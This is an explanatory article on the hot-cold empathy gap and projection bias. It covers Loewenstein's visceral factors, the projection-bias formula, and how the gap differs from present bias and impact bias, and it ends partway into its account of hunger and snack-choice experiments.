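# The hot-cold empathy gap: why people mispredict their own choices when a trade-off is imagined and not yet felt

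## What the hot-cold empathy gap is and how it is measured

The hot-cold empathy gap is people's tendency to underestimate how much a state they are not in, such as hunger, pain or fear, would change what they want and do. Psychologists and economists study it mainly as an error people make about themselves. For example, a patient agrees to a painful examination next month but declines a sedative, because sedation would take up the rest of the day and a few minutes of pain seem worth enduring for a free afternoon. During the examination, the patient is in pain, asks for the sedative and would give up much more than an afternoon to have it. The patient knew the facts beforehand but mispredicted how they would weigh pain against time once they felt the pain.

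### Hot states, cold states and visceral factors

A person is in a hot state when they currently feel a bodily drive or emotion, such as hunger, pain, craving or fear, and in a cold state when they do not. The labels apply to one drive at a time, so someone who has just eaten and has a toothache is in a cold state for hunger and a hot state for pain.

The hot-cold empathy gap builds on the concept of visceral factors, which the economist George Loewenstein defined in *Out of Control* (1996). These states are pleasant or, more often, unpleasant in themselves, and they change how much a person wants other things. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and also makes a person want food more. Visceral factors include hunger, thirst, sexual desire, physical pain, moods, emotions and drug craving.

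Loewenstein distinguished visceral factors from tastes. A taste for barbecued chicken is information in memory about how much a person likes it. Tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection, and the changes tend to last. Hunger, a visceral factor, comes and goes within hours, depends predictably on how long ago a person ate and what food is near, and does not change lasting preferences. Loewenstein granted that the two are not completely separate, since a taste for chicken is part of the reason the smell of charcoal and grease makes a person hungry.

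Mistakes about these states are surprising because the states recur regularly. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, point out that nearly everyone moves between hunger and satiation at least once a day. Unfamiliarity therefore cannot easily explain a wrong forecast about hunger.

It is less clear how far the idea extends beyond bodily drives. In *Thinking about Feeling*, Nordgren (2007) grouped drives with moods and emotions because all of them are feelings that motivate action and affect attention and memory. But Nordgren knew of only one published study, on the fear of embarrassment, that had found the gap outside bodily drives. In *Changing Places*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) also counted gambling with real money and the reluctance to part with an object one owns. The last case fits less well, since owning an object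 is a hot state only if the prospect of giving it up hurts.

### Two directions and three kinds of judgment

The cold-to-hot gap is the error people make in a cold state about a hot one. The patient who declines the sedative makes this error, as does the smoker who feels no craving and is sure of being able to quit at any time. The hot-to-cold gap is the reverse. Hungry shoppers buy food as though they will stay hungry, and Nordgren gives the example of a novice drinker who vows during a first hangover never to drink again. People in a hot state underestimate how much their current feeling shapes what they want, so they expect their wishes to outlast it.

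Nordgren also tells a story about the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who struggled with opium addiction. After a heavy night, Coleridge would hire porters to keep him out of the opium dens by force. As the craving grew, he would hire more porters to scare off the first ones. Nordgren offers this as a case of the cold-to-hot gap, but it is an odd one because Coleridge clearly foresaw that he would want opium. He failed to predict how far he would go to get it. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin assume the same pattern in their economic model of projection bias, in which people correctly predict the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how much they will change.

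People make the same error when they look back on past behaviour as when they predict their own. Loewenstein proposed that, as time passes, people forget how strongly a visceral factor drove them, and so become puzzled by what they did. He cites an observation by Irena Scherbakowa, who had conducted hundreds of interviews with victims of Stalin's terror. Some of them had betrayed friends or confessed to invented crimes after interrogators kept them standing for hours or stopped them sleeping. Years later, the memory may have haunted these people in particular, because the methods now seemed too mild to explain what they had done. Experiments in *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* are consistent with this. People who were not tired, for example, underestimated how much tiredness had affected past behaviour, including their own.

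The third kind of judgment is about other people. Van Boven and colleagues argue that people predict how someone else will react by first imagining themselves in that person's situation and then adjusting for the differences between them. If so, an error about oneself carries over into the judgment of others. The argument also explains why "empathy" is a reasonable word for a mistake about oneself, since predicting oneself in a different state is a little like predicting another person.

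### When a change of preference is an error

A change of preference between states is not in itself a mistake. As Loewenstein says, it makes sense to eat when hungry and to take painkillers when in pain. Economists call such preferences state-dependent. *The Behavioral Economics of Intrapersonal Conflict* (2021) gives the examples of people who prefer apples when full and chocolate bars when hungry, and who value a winter jacket more on a cold day. It distinguishes these preferences from present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now, in which the passage of time alone changes the preference.

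So the patient may have had good reasons both to decline the sedative and to ask for it later. The error was failing to predict the change in preference. If the patient had told the doctor, "I would rather keep my afternoon, though I know I will beg for the sedative when the time comes," the preference would still have reversed, but there would have been no empathy gap.

Read and van Leeuwen's *Predicting Hunger* (1998) argues that when a choice has delayed consequences, the preferences that will prevail when those consequences occur should govern it. This rule works well for snacks and probably for sedatives, but less well for addiction, where the preference that will prevail is often the one the person is trying to overcome.

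People can also act against their own interests under a strong feeling even when they predicted correctly what they would do. Someone with a phobia may know that a spider is harmless and that he will run from it, and still run. *Out of Control* covers both this loss of control and the empathy gap, which are easy to confuse because they often occur together. One premise of the paper is that the visceral factors a person feels now have a disproportionate effect on behaviour. The other, which describes the empathy gap, is that people give too little weight to visceral factors they will feel later, have felt before, or see in someone else.

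Nordgren also distinguishes the empathy gap from impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. Impact bias is the usual mistake when people predict how an event will make them feel, for example how much happier they would be in California. The empathy gap is a mistake in predicting how a feeling will affect behaviour. A patient could expect the examination to hurt more than it does and still underestimate how much pain of that strength affects a person's choices.

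### From Adam Smith to Loewenstein

Adam Smith described the problem in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* in 1759. Though our brother is on the rack, Smith wrote, as long as we are at ease "our senses will never inform us of what he suffers". We can understand his suffering only by imagining what we would feel in his place. Van Boven and colleagues open their chapter with this passage and attribute much of the empathy gap to mistakes in that imagining, since people at ease mispredict how they themselves would react on the rack.

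Smith was writing about other people, and Loewenstein's 1996 paper extended the point to a person's own past and future. Loewenstein wrote that there is an "empathic gulf" in appreciating someone else's pain, hunger or fear, and he believed that virtually the same gulf exists when people remember or anticipate their own.

The paper sets out seven propositions, a word Loewenstein chose to signal that they were tentative, and gives most of them in symbols as well as in prose. The one about predicting oneself runs roughly as follows. Let v(x, a) be the value a person places on consuming x when a visceral factor stands at level a, and let v̂(x, a) be the value the person predicts beforehand. Write a for mild hunger and a′ for strong hunger. Suppose that someone who has just had lunch predicts that a bowl of soup under strong hunger would be worth exactly as much as a full dinner under mild hunger:

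v̂(soup, a′) = v̂(dinner, a)

Loewenstein's proposition is that the real values will then come out unequal:

v(soup, a′) > v(dinner, a)

The forecast allowed something for the hunger, but too little.

A separate proposition is that people give little weight to future discomfort when they make decisions in advance. This makes them more willing to commit themselves, whereas failing to predict their own behaviour makes them less likely to do so. For example, a person who gives little weight in the evening to the pain of getting up will readily put the alarm clock on the far side of the room, but a person who fails to foresee how hard getting up will be may see no need to. Studies of advance decisions and of predictions may therefore measure different things, even when both concern the same hot state.

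By 1998 Read and van Leeuwen were testing what they called an intrapersonal empathy gap, crediting the 1996 paper. In 2005 Loewenstein set out the full idea and applied it to medicine. People in a cold state fail to appreciate how hot states will affect their preferences and behaviour. People in a hot state underestimate how much it is influencing them, so they overestimate how stable their current preferences are. People also make both errors when judging others. He wrote that, among other consequences, healthy people take too much risk and clinicians undertreat patients' pain.

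### Four senses of utility

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes four senses of utility, and much of this research depends on that distinction. Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain of an outcome as the person lives through it. Remembered utility is the person's later judgment of how good or bad it was. Predicted utility is the person's belief beforehand about how good or bad it will be. Decision utility is the weight the outcome carries in the person's choices, and observers infer it from those choices.

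Economists have mostly worked with decision utility alone. This makes a mistaken choice hard to describe, because whatever people pick counts as what they wanted. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary patient who has profound amnesia and two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. The toasters have the same decision utility but very different experienced utility.

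The empathy gap does not fit neatly under any one of the four headings. A patient might correctly predict pain of seven out of ten and still not know how that much pain will change their priorities. Loewenstein similarly distinguishes knowing that one will be hungry from appreciating how the hunger will affect one's behaviour. The patient has wrongly forecast their own later decision utility, but predicted utility, as Kahneman and colleagues define it, covers only forecasts of the experience.

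### Two tests of the gap

The weaker test compares predictions with one another. Experimenters assign people, ideally at random, to a hot or a cold state and ask everyone to predict their behaviour in the same situation. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so they would behave alike on average in that situation. If their average predictions differ, at least one group must be wrong. The test is cheap to run, and researchers can use it for situations they could not stage, such as being lost in the woods without water.

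A difference between the two groups' predictions does not show which group is wrong, or by how much. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge this about a study in which sexually aroused men gave higher estimates than unaroused men of how likely they were to behave aggressively on a date. The result fits their account only if the true likelihood is even higher than the aroused men estimated, and the experimenters could not observe what anyone would do.

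The stronger test compares people's predictions with what they then do, which shows whether the predictions were wrong and in which direction. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people predicted whether, after trying some geography questions, they would choose a candy bar or the answers. They chose the answers more often than they had predicted.

The same people can predict and then act, as in that study, or one group can predict while another faces the real situation. People who have announced a prediction may feel some pressure to live up to it, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. In an experiment with coffee mugs at two universities, owners who had earlier predicted their selling price asked for less than owners who had made no prediction, which hints at this effect, though the groups were small (13 to 22 people). Using separate groups removes that pressure,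 but the results are then reliable only if the groups are comparable.

A failed prediction may also have nothing to do with the state a person is in. Someone who overrates their own courage will overpredict it in any mood. The most informative designs therefore vary the state in which people make the forecast and also find out what they want when the moment arrives. *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps* reports an experiment that varied people's hunger both when they bid for snacks and when they ate them. Other studies assume which state people are in. Van Boven and colleagues assumed that people who only imagined an embarrassing performance were less aroused than people who faced one, and *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* likewise treats hypothetical choices about unpleasant food as cold-state choices.

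A person may predict their own choice correctly only by luck. Someone who is hungry now and will also be hungry next Tuesday can predict Tuesday's choice well just by assuming they will feel then as they do now. *Hot-cold empathy gaps and the grounds of authenticity* (Helton and Register, 2023) argues on this basis that such predictions, even when accurate, do not typically amount to knowledge.

Published demonstrations of the cold-to-hot gap outnumber those of the hot-to-cold gap. Van Boven and colleagues list nine cold-to-hot findings and two hot-to-cold ones. They suspect this is because the cold-to-hot gap bears more directly on addiction, sexual arousal and other problem behaviour in the heat of the moment, which applied researchers want to explain. Loewenstein, in Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022), likewise said that people make their worst mistakes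 in a cold state.

Some of the imbalance may come from how findings are labelled. When hungry and full people make different forecasts and nobody checks what they later choose, the difference could come from either group. Van Boven and colleagues take an example of each direction from the same paper on food. The number of demonstrations also doesn't indicate the size of the error. In the snack experiment, hungry people bid 20 cents too much for food they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for food they would eat when hungry.

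## Why it happens: explanations and a formal model

In the snack experiment, hungry and full people made errors of almost the same size, so a good explanation has to cover both. Psychologists have looked for one in how feelings affect the mind and how people remember them. Economists have mostly left the cause open and written the error as a formula, which they use to predict what people will plan and buy.

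### What a strong feeling changes

Van Boven and colleagues argue that emotion, which for them includes hunger, pain and craving, changes people's attention, sense of distance, interpretation of events and readiness to act. People have little or no introspective access to these changes, so they can't allow for them in a forecast.

Frightening things capture and hold attention, and drug craving shifts attention from competing goals to getting the drug. In the same way, the patient who declined a sedative may have thought mostly about the free afternoon when deciding, but may hardly think of it during the examination. To foresee this, the patient would have to imagine being unable to think about much besides the pain while still free to think about anything.

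Emotion also makes events seem closer in time, and threatening objects look physically nearer than harmless ones. Distance in turn affects emotion, as an emotional event arouses people less when they view it from further away. This is one reason an examination is hard to judge a month ahead.

People interpret things in ways that match their feelings. After listening to depressing music, they see more sadness and rejection in other people's faces, and they judge outcomes that fit their mood to be more likely. This may help explain the hot-to-cold gap, because a frightened person sees the danger as a fact about the situation and so has no particular reason to expect to see it differently tomorrow.

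Finally, feelings prepare people to act. Anger makes them surer of their conclusions and quicker to act on them, fear prepares them to escape, and sadness makes them passive. Disgust lowers the value people place on objects unrelated to its cause, an effect few people would think to include in a forecast.

The evidence for each of these effects is fairly good, but most of it comes from studies of emotion in general. It shows that feelings change people in ways they don't notice, but doesn't by itself show that this causes their bad forecasts. A direct test would measure, for example, how far pain narrows attention and check whether the people who least expect the narrowing also make the worst predictions.

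### Memory and insufficient adjustment

Another explanation, from Loewenstein's 1996 paper, is that people remember images and words much better than bodily sensations. A person can remember that a toothache was terrible, how long it lasted and what they gave up to see a dentist that day, without feeling any of the pain again. The paper cites a survey by the psychologist Stephen Morley in which people recalled a painful event and none reported re-experiencing the pain. On this account, the calm patient knows that the last examination was bad, but that knowledge barely offsets the appeal of a free afternoon.

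The memory account would explain why daily experience of hunger does not correct the error. People remember that they were hungry, but the feeling is gone by the time they need it for a forecast. The account fits the cold-to-hot gap better than the hot-to-cold gap, though. Hungry shoppers who buy too much have also failed to imagine being full, and fullness is not the kind of intense sensation that memory fails to store.

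In a 2002 draft of *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein and colleagues give an explanation that does not depend on emotion. They point out that the error resembles some purely intellectual mistakes. After an event, people overestimate how well they could have predicted it, and they also overestimate how many others know what they know. In each case the judgment falls between the truth and the person's present point of view. A plausible common mechanism is anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from how things look to them now and correct too little. If that is right, the empathy gap is one case of a general habit, and strong feelings matter mainly because they require a large correction.

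These explanations are compatible, and the evidence so far doesn't show how much each contributes. They all predict, roughly, that a person's forecast will fall between their present tastes and their true future ones.

### The projection-bias model

Loewenstein and colleagues turned that prediction into a formula in the published version of their paper in 2003. It needs the following symbols:

- c is consumption, in a broad sense that includes enduring an examination or owning a tent as well as eating.
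- s is the state the person will be in when the consumption happens. A state is anything that shifts tastes, such as hunger, addiction or how used a person is to an illness.
- s′ is the state the person is in now, while making the prediction.
- u(c, s) is the utility the person will really get from c in state s.
- u(c, s′) is the utility of the same consumption by the person's present tastes.
- ũ(c, s | s′) is the utility the person predicts, from state s′, for consuming c in state s.
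- α (alpha) is the strength of the bias, a number from 0 to 1.

Predicted utility is then a weighted average of the truth and the present:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

When α = 0, the second term disappears and the person predicts future tastes correctly. As α rises, the person still gets the direction of the change right but increasingly underestimates its size. At α = 1, the first term disappears and the person expects future tastes to be the same as present ones.

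Suppose an ordeal costs a person 10 units of utility when they feel it, but by the priorities of someone calm it seems to cost only 4. A calm person with α = 0.5 predicts a cost of

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

Someone offers this person a payment worth 8 units to go through with the ordeal. In advance, the person accepts, because 8 is more than 7. When the moment comes, the ordeal's disutility is 10, so the person refuses. If the agreement is binding, they have to go through with it and end up 2 units worse off than if they had never made the agreement.

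With α = 0, the same person would have predicted a cost of 10 and turned the offer down at once. With α = 1, they would have predicted 4 and accepted as little as 5. The predicted cost is 10 − 6α, so anyone with an α above one third accepts the payment of 8 and later wants to back out. A person with α = 0.5 predicts a cost of 7, so they would refuse 6 both times and accept 11 both times. Only offers between 7 and 10 reveal this person's error, so a study that uses only amounts outside that range can miss a large bias.

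The example assumes that the payment is worth 8 units to the person whether they are calm or in pain. Like the model, it also assumes that the person knows which state they will be in and misjudges only how that state will change their tastes. Loewenstein and colleagues note that the model would change little if people instead understood how each state affects their tastes but underestimated how much their state would change.

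The formula is deliberately simple, and the paper that introduced it lists what it leaves out. It uses one α for everything, which implies that a person who has never used cocaine can predict an addict's cravings as well as their own thirst. It also makes the bias equally strong in both directions, so it can't describe someone who predicts hunger well when full but predicts fullness badly when hungry. The snack experiment suggests that this second simplification causes little error for food, but there is much less reason to trust either simplification for addiction.

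People generally foresee the direction of a change, but Loewenstein and colleagues found one possible exception in noise. People seem to expect to get used to it, although they tend to grow more irritated.

### Plans and purchases

A person with projection bias bases plans on a wrong forecast of their future tastes, and revises those plans when their tastes change more than expected. But Loewenstein and colleagues prove that plans stay the same if the difference in utility between any two options does not depend on the person's state. Their example is a student who starts smoking at college and intends to quit at graduation. A student who underestimates only how much smoking will damage their health will be worse off than expected but will still quit on schedule, whereas one who underestimates how much they will crave cigarettes may keep smoking.

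The same reasoning applies to slower changes, such as getting used to a higher standard of living. The 2002 draft works through an extreme case with α = 1. A person will live for 60 years, earns $1,000 in each year of work, enjoys retirement, and gets used each year to whatever they spent the year before. In the first year, they plan to work for 27 years and spend $450 a year. A year later, now used to $450, they plan to work for 29 years and spend $484, and the year after that, 30 years and $501. The revisions continue, and the person ends up working all 60 years. The draft cautions against reading too much into this result, since it assumes that people get used to spending but never to leisure.

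Durable goods raise a different problem, because a buyer has to judge on one day how much they will enjoy something on many others. Let μ₁ be what a day's use seems worth on the day of purchase, μ̄ the average value of a day's use, D the number of days the product lasts and P its price. The purchase is really worth Dμ̄ − P, but Loewenstein and colleagues show that to a buyer with projection bias it seems worth

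Dμ̄ + αD(μ₁ − μ̄) − P

The middle term is the error, which is positive on days when the buyer is keener on the product than usual and negative on days when they are less keen.

For example, suppose a tent costs $120 and will last for 100 days of use, each worth $1 on average. The tent is worth $100, so it is not worth buying. On a sunny Saturday, when a day in a tent seems worth $1.60, a buyer with α = 0.5 values each future day at $1.30 and the whole tent at $130, and buys it. On a wet Monday, when a day in a tent seems worth 40 cents, the same buyer would value the tent at $70 and would wrongly turn it down even at $90.

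With a single chance to buy, people can err by buying too much or too little. But most shoppers can come back, which tilts the result toward buying too much. Someone who wrongly passes up the tent on Monday can still buy it on Saturday, but usually can't undo a mistaken purchase. In the example, the person buys the tent if camping seems worth at least $1.40 on any one day. Field studies of weather and purchases test this prediction.

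Buyers who underestimate how much a product's novelty will wear off will overvalue it even on an average day. If people grow fonder of a product as they use it, they will undervalue it at first, and Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that sellers may offer free trials for this reason. They also suggest that sellers gain from exciting customers and rushing them into a decision, a tactic that cooling-off laws counteract. A health club can similarly sell a year's membership to a visitor who is enthusiastic that day.

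### Planning work while rested

People usually decide how much work to take on before they are tired. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (Kaufmann, 2021) applies the model to this situation. Each further hour of work is more unpleasant than the last, and a rested person underestimates by how much. The paper, which is purely theoretical, shows that this error is sometimes harmless.

Kaufmann's first example is Anna, a student with α = 0.5 who has an exam tomorrow. Every hour of study brings her 3 units of benefit. The unpleasantness of studying starts at 0 and rises steadily by 1 unit per hour, so she should stop after three hours. At the start of the day she feels no fatigue, so she expects studying to become only half as unpleasant as it will, and plans to study for six hours. After two hours her plan has shrunk to four hours in total. After three hours the unpleasantness equals the benefit,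 and she stops.

Anna did exactly the right amount of work even though her forecast was wrong all along, because she only needed to know how she felt at the time to decide whether to go on for another minute.

A wrong forecast causes problems when another decision depends on it. Elaine has two equally valuable problem sets, and the economics one is due first. She plans to spend five hours on each, so she moves on to mathematics after five hours. But she is tired by then and stops after three. If she had foreseen this, she would have left economics sooner. Kaufmann concludes that projection bias leads people to spend too long on whatever comes first, including tasks that are urgent but unimportant.

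Tasks that are rewarded only on completion cause a different problem. Alice, who also has α = 0.5, is considering a college application that takes six hours. On the same scale, the work will involve 18 units of unpleasantness, but at the start she expects only 9. Suppose the application is worth 11 to her, so she starts. (Kaufmann makes it worth 12, but at that value the formula leaves her just willing to finish.) As she tires, the unpleasantness she expects from each remaining hour rises, and this outweighs the progress she has made. After about 50 minutes, finishing seems to involve more than 11 units of unpleasantness, and she gives up.

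She is better off giving up. She lost less than half a unit by spending the 50 minutes, but she would have lost 7 units by finishing. If she had promised a friend in the morning that she would finish, she would have been committed to the worse choice.

If the deadline is months away, she can make the same mistake every day. She starts work each morning rested and optimistic, decides to drop the project when she gets tired, and starts again the next day. Kaufmann shows that, for some rewards, such a person does almost all the work but never finishes. This can happen even when α is very small, but only for a narrow range of rewards.

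The people in Kaufmann's model never learn from their prediction errors, which he regards as its most limiting assumption. Real students sometimes notice that they never study for as long as they planned. Advice such as "never shop on an empty stomach" also suggests that people know about the error in general, even if they still make it in particular cases.

### Present bias

Present bias can produce the same change of mind in someone who predicts their feelings perfectly. In the usual model, a person counts present utility at full value and multiplies all later utility by β (beta), a number less than 1. They also multiply later utility by δ (delta) for each period of delay, but δ is close enough to 1 to ignore over a few weeks.

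Suppose a person with β = 0.7 is offered money worth 12 units of utility to go through an ordeal next month that has a disutility of 10, and they will spend the money some time after the ordeal. Today both are in the future, so the ordeal counts as 7 and the money as 8.4, and the person accepts. On the day, the ordeal counts as the full 10 while the money still counts as 8.4, so the person refuses, even though they made no mistake about how much the ordeal would hurt. Economists call the person sophisticated if they expected to refuse and naive if they did not.

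Loewenstein and colleagues distinguish projection bias from present bias. In present bias, a person's real preferences conflict over time, so the person can be fully aware of the conflict. A person with projection bias has consistent preferences but forecasts them wrongly. People can know that they tend to make such errors, but they can't believe a particular forecast while knowing it is wrong.

The difference affects whether a binding commitment is good advice. A commitment may help a person with present bias who keeps putting off a worthwhile project, but Alice would lose from one because her morning plan was the mistake.

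O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) warn in *Present Bias* that economists sometimes attribute behaviour to present bias when something else, such as projection bias, is more likely the cause. For example, some people keep buying snacks in small packets although large ones are cheaper per snack. They may know they are present-biased and want to limit how much they eat at home, or they may simply predict, every time they shop, that they won't be very hungry later.

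To distinguish present bias from projection bias, a researcher has to vary people's state and the timing of the consequences separately. The researcher can ask hungry and full people to choose a snack for the same time next week. Neither group gets the snack right away, so present bias should not make their choices differ, but projection bias would. The researcher can also keep people equally hungry or tired and ask some about work to do now and others about work to do next week. A difference between those groups points to present bias. If the researcher instead asks rested people about next week and tired people about today, both state and timing change, and either bias could explain the result.

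To estimate β, researchers need choices between now and later, and choices between two later dates. To find out whether people are naive, they also need people's predictions of their own choices, or decisions that depend on those predictions. O'Donoghue and Rabin add that the choices should involve something people feel at the time, such as effort. Someone who can borrow or draw on savings can take a payment next month and still spend money today, so researchers can learn little about their patience from the payment date they choose. Consistent with this, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) found in *Working Over Time* that participants showed very little inconsistency over time when they chose between payments, and considerably more when they chose when to do tedious work.

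*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019) measured both present bias and projection bias in the same people. Over seven weeks, Augenblick and Rabin asked 100 participants how many transcription tasks they would do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gives a β of about 0.83. They also chose 4–12% fewer when they had just done some of the work, as projection bias predicts. Both biases therefore seem real, and their effects on choices about unpleasant work are broadly similar in size.

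How well people foresee their present bias is less clear. Augenblick and Rabin estimated that their participants foresaw only 9–18% of it. In an online experiment accepted for publication in 2026, Cerrone and co-authors found that participants chose 14% fewer tasks and predicted they would choose 10% fewer, which suggests they foresaw most of their bias. If people can foresee that much, some reversals that look like empathy gaps involve no failure of prediction.

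In data from everyday life, where researchers don't control people's states, the direction of the errors can help distinguish projection bias from naive present bias. In Loewenstein and colleagues' analysis of saving, naive present bias makes people save less than they planned whatever happens to their wealth. Projection bias makes them save less than planned while they are getting richer, because they underestimate how used they will become to spending more. It makes them save more than planned while they are getting poorer. Loewenstein and colleagues also think impulse purchases of durable goods point more to projection bias than to present bias, since most of the enjoyment comes later. Overeating potato chips fits present bias better, since the pleasure is immediate and each decision is small.

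### The apparent conflict with impact bias

Impact bias, the overestimation of future feelings, seems to contradict the empathy gap. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson did much of the research on it. In one of Gilbert's studies, assistant professors at the University of Texas predicted how they would feel at various times after getting or being refused tenure. Former assistant professors who had been through the decision reported how they felt. The first group predicted the immediate effect fairly accurately but expected both the joy and the disappointment to last much longer than the second group reported.

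Gilbert and Wilson attribute much of the error in predictions about bad events to immune neglect. When people predict, they overlook their "psychological immune system", which helps them explain away and get used to misfortune.

Studies of illness show the same pattern. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, healthy people predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it 0.56. In another study, people waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year later. Those who received a kidney had a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who did not had a higher one.

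Researchers disagree about how much of this is a product of the questions. Levine, Lench, Kaplan and Safer argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that in a typical study, people's predictions and their later reports are about different things. When people are asked how they will feel in general after an election, they tend to answer how they will feel about the election. Later they report how they feel in general, when they may not be thinking about the election. When the researchers asked about feelings toward the event both times, people predicted the strength of those feelings accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013) that the critique overlooked a substantial literature that contradicts it.

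The critique is stronger for predictions of how intense a feeling will be at first than for how long it will last. Someone who expects to be miserable for years after being denied tenure, but isn't, has made an important mistake even if thinking about the decision still hurts.

An older worry is that patients and healthy people use rating scales differently. A dialysis patient might rate a day 0.8 because it was good compared with other days on dialysis. Loewenstein and colleagues conceded in 2000 that this could exaggerate both how well people adapt and how badly they predict it. By 2003 they had some answers. More precise scales had widened the difference between patients and healthy people. Prompting healthy people to think about adaptation had moved their predictions closer to the patients' ratings. Prompting them to think about the rest of their lives had made their estimates lower and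 less accurate, though it should have helped if they were simply concentrating too much on the illness.

If impact bias is at least partly real, it has to be reconciled with the empathy gap, and the projection-bias formula is the neatest way to do this. Suppose that being refused tenure feels like a loss of 10 at first and a loss of 2 five years later, once the person has got used to it. Someone with α = 0.5 whose present tastes put the loss at 10 will predict a loss of 6 after five years. This forecast is too high and the forecast of 7 for the ordeal was too low, but both fall halfway between the value under present tastes and the true value. In both cases people expect too little change, so they overestimate feelings that fade and underestimate feelings that grow.

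This explains well why people mispredict how long feelings last, and why the transplant patients erred in both directions. But the formula does not predict that people will overestimate how bad the first hour after bad news will be, because nobody has adapted by then. If people do overestimate it, there must be another cause.

Van Boven and colleagues resolve the logical contradiction with the same distinction Nordgren uses, between predicting feelings and predicting behaviour. People may underestimate their own response in both cases, because they fail to foresee that they will talk themselves out of a bad feeling and that they will act to escape it. For example, a person facing an embarrassing performance might dismiss it as a silly experiment or refuse to perform.

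But the distinction between feelings and choices can't be the whole answer, because people sometimes underestimate feelings too. Van Boven and colleagues themselves cite a study in which people who had recently broken up with a partner felt worse on Valentine's Day than they had predicted. People who declined a gamble also underestimated how displeased they would be to learn they would have won.

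For these cases they suggest that the direction of the error depends on attention. Valentine's Day keeps reminding people of what they have lost, so they feel more than they expected, whereas errands and other distractions after a tenure decision make the feeling weaker than predicted. This explanation covers more of the findings than the other proposals, but it is also the easiest to fit to a result after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to specify beforehand which events will hold people's attention, ask the same people to predict both their feelings and their choices, and then record both as the event begins and again weeks later.

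## Experiments that compare people in different states: hunger, craving and arousal

Hunger is easy to study because experimenters can ask people to fast or eat and can offer them real food, so people who choose badly in advance risk getting something they don't want. The most informative studies of this kind are two experiments on snacks that did this and also varied how hungry people would be later. Thirst, craving and sexual arousal are harder to study, and several well-known experiments on them asked participants about a situation that none of them then faced.

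### Snacks chosen a week ahead

For *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen offered free snacks to employees at banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam. They said they would bring the snacks in a week, either just after lunch or at around half past four or five, and asked each person what they would like then. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were Mars bars, Snickers bars, crisps and a Dutch nut snack. A week later they came back at the promised time and let people choose again, regardless of what they had first picked.

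The time of day determined how hungry people were. Each person made the first choice either after lunch or late in the afternoon, and the second choice at one of the same two times, which gave four groups of 50.

| Hungry at first choice | Hungry at second choice | Chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead (of 50) | Chose one on the day (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 39 | 46 |
| No | Yes | 27 | 44 |
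| Yes | No | 22 | 41 |
| No | No | 13 | 35 |

The counts for the day itself can be calculated from the percentages of people who changed their minds. The paper's figures for the advance choices are inconsistent by one person in two of the groups.

Among people who would be hungry when the snack came, 39 chose an unhealthy one if they were also hungry when choosing, but only 27 did if they had just had lunch. Among people who would be full when it came, the numbers were 22 and 13. Hunger when choosing therefore affected choices for a time when that hunger would no longer matter. If everyone was trying to pick what they would want when the snack came, some were wrong, but the advance choices alone don't show which group was.

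People did make some allowance for their future hunger. In the paper's regression, being hungry while choosing raised the share of unhealthy choices by 19 percentage points, and expecting to be hungry later raised it by 32 points, though the difference between these effects is not statistically significant. Present hunger therefore accounted for 19 of the combined 51 points, which would make α about 0.37 in the projection-bias formula. This figure is rough because the formula describes utility, while the regression measures shares of people.

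The paper also reports "empathy gaps" of 30 and 36 percentage points, but these are the effects of future hunger. They measure how far people adjusted to the state they expected to be in, so a larger gap means that people made more allowance for the future. By the counts in the table, present hunger had an effect of 24 points for people who would be hungry later and 18 points for people who would be full.

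Something besides hunger affected the choices on the day, so comparing them with people's predictions doesn't isolate the empathy gap. Every group took more unhealthy snacks than it had planned to, and the largest increase, from 13 to 35, was among people who had just had lunch both times. Their hunger had not changed, so an empathy gap can't explain the increase. Read and van Leeuwen compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. These smokers know how much they want to smoke, but demand more self-control of their future selves than of their present ones.

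This general change also hides any hot-to-cold gap. Such a gap should make hungry people choose too many unhealthy snacks for a time when they will be full. Instead they chose too few, as 22 of them chose one in advance and 41 wanted one when the time came. The only evidence of a hot-to-cold gap in this experiment is that they chose more unhealthy snacks in advance than people who were full when they chose.

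Even the effect of present hunger has other possible explanations. Late in the afternoon, people are also tired and have nearly finished work, which may affect what they choose. Hunger may also make people less patient in general. Neuroscience News' *Don't make major decisions on an empty stomach* describes a study from Dundee in which people were normally willing to wait 35 days for a reward to double, but only 3 days when they were hungry. They became less patient even when the reward could not relieve their hunger. Someone that impatient may choose a chocolate bar for next week because they care less about their long-term health, even if they predict next week's appetite correctly. However, experiments on hunger and patience conflict. In one, fasting made people less patient about food but more patient about money.

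### Are the two directions equally large?

Fisher and Rangel avoided most of these problems in an experiment published as *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps* and described in full in a doctoral thesis (Fisher, 2015). They brought 101 Caltech students to the laboratory twice, at the same time of day, three to five days apart. Before each session, they told students either to fast for four hours or to eat a large snack within the last half hour. Twenty-four students were hungry both times, 27 were full both times, 27 were hungry and then full, and 23 were full and then hungry.

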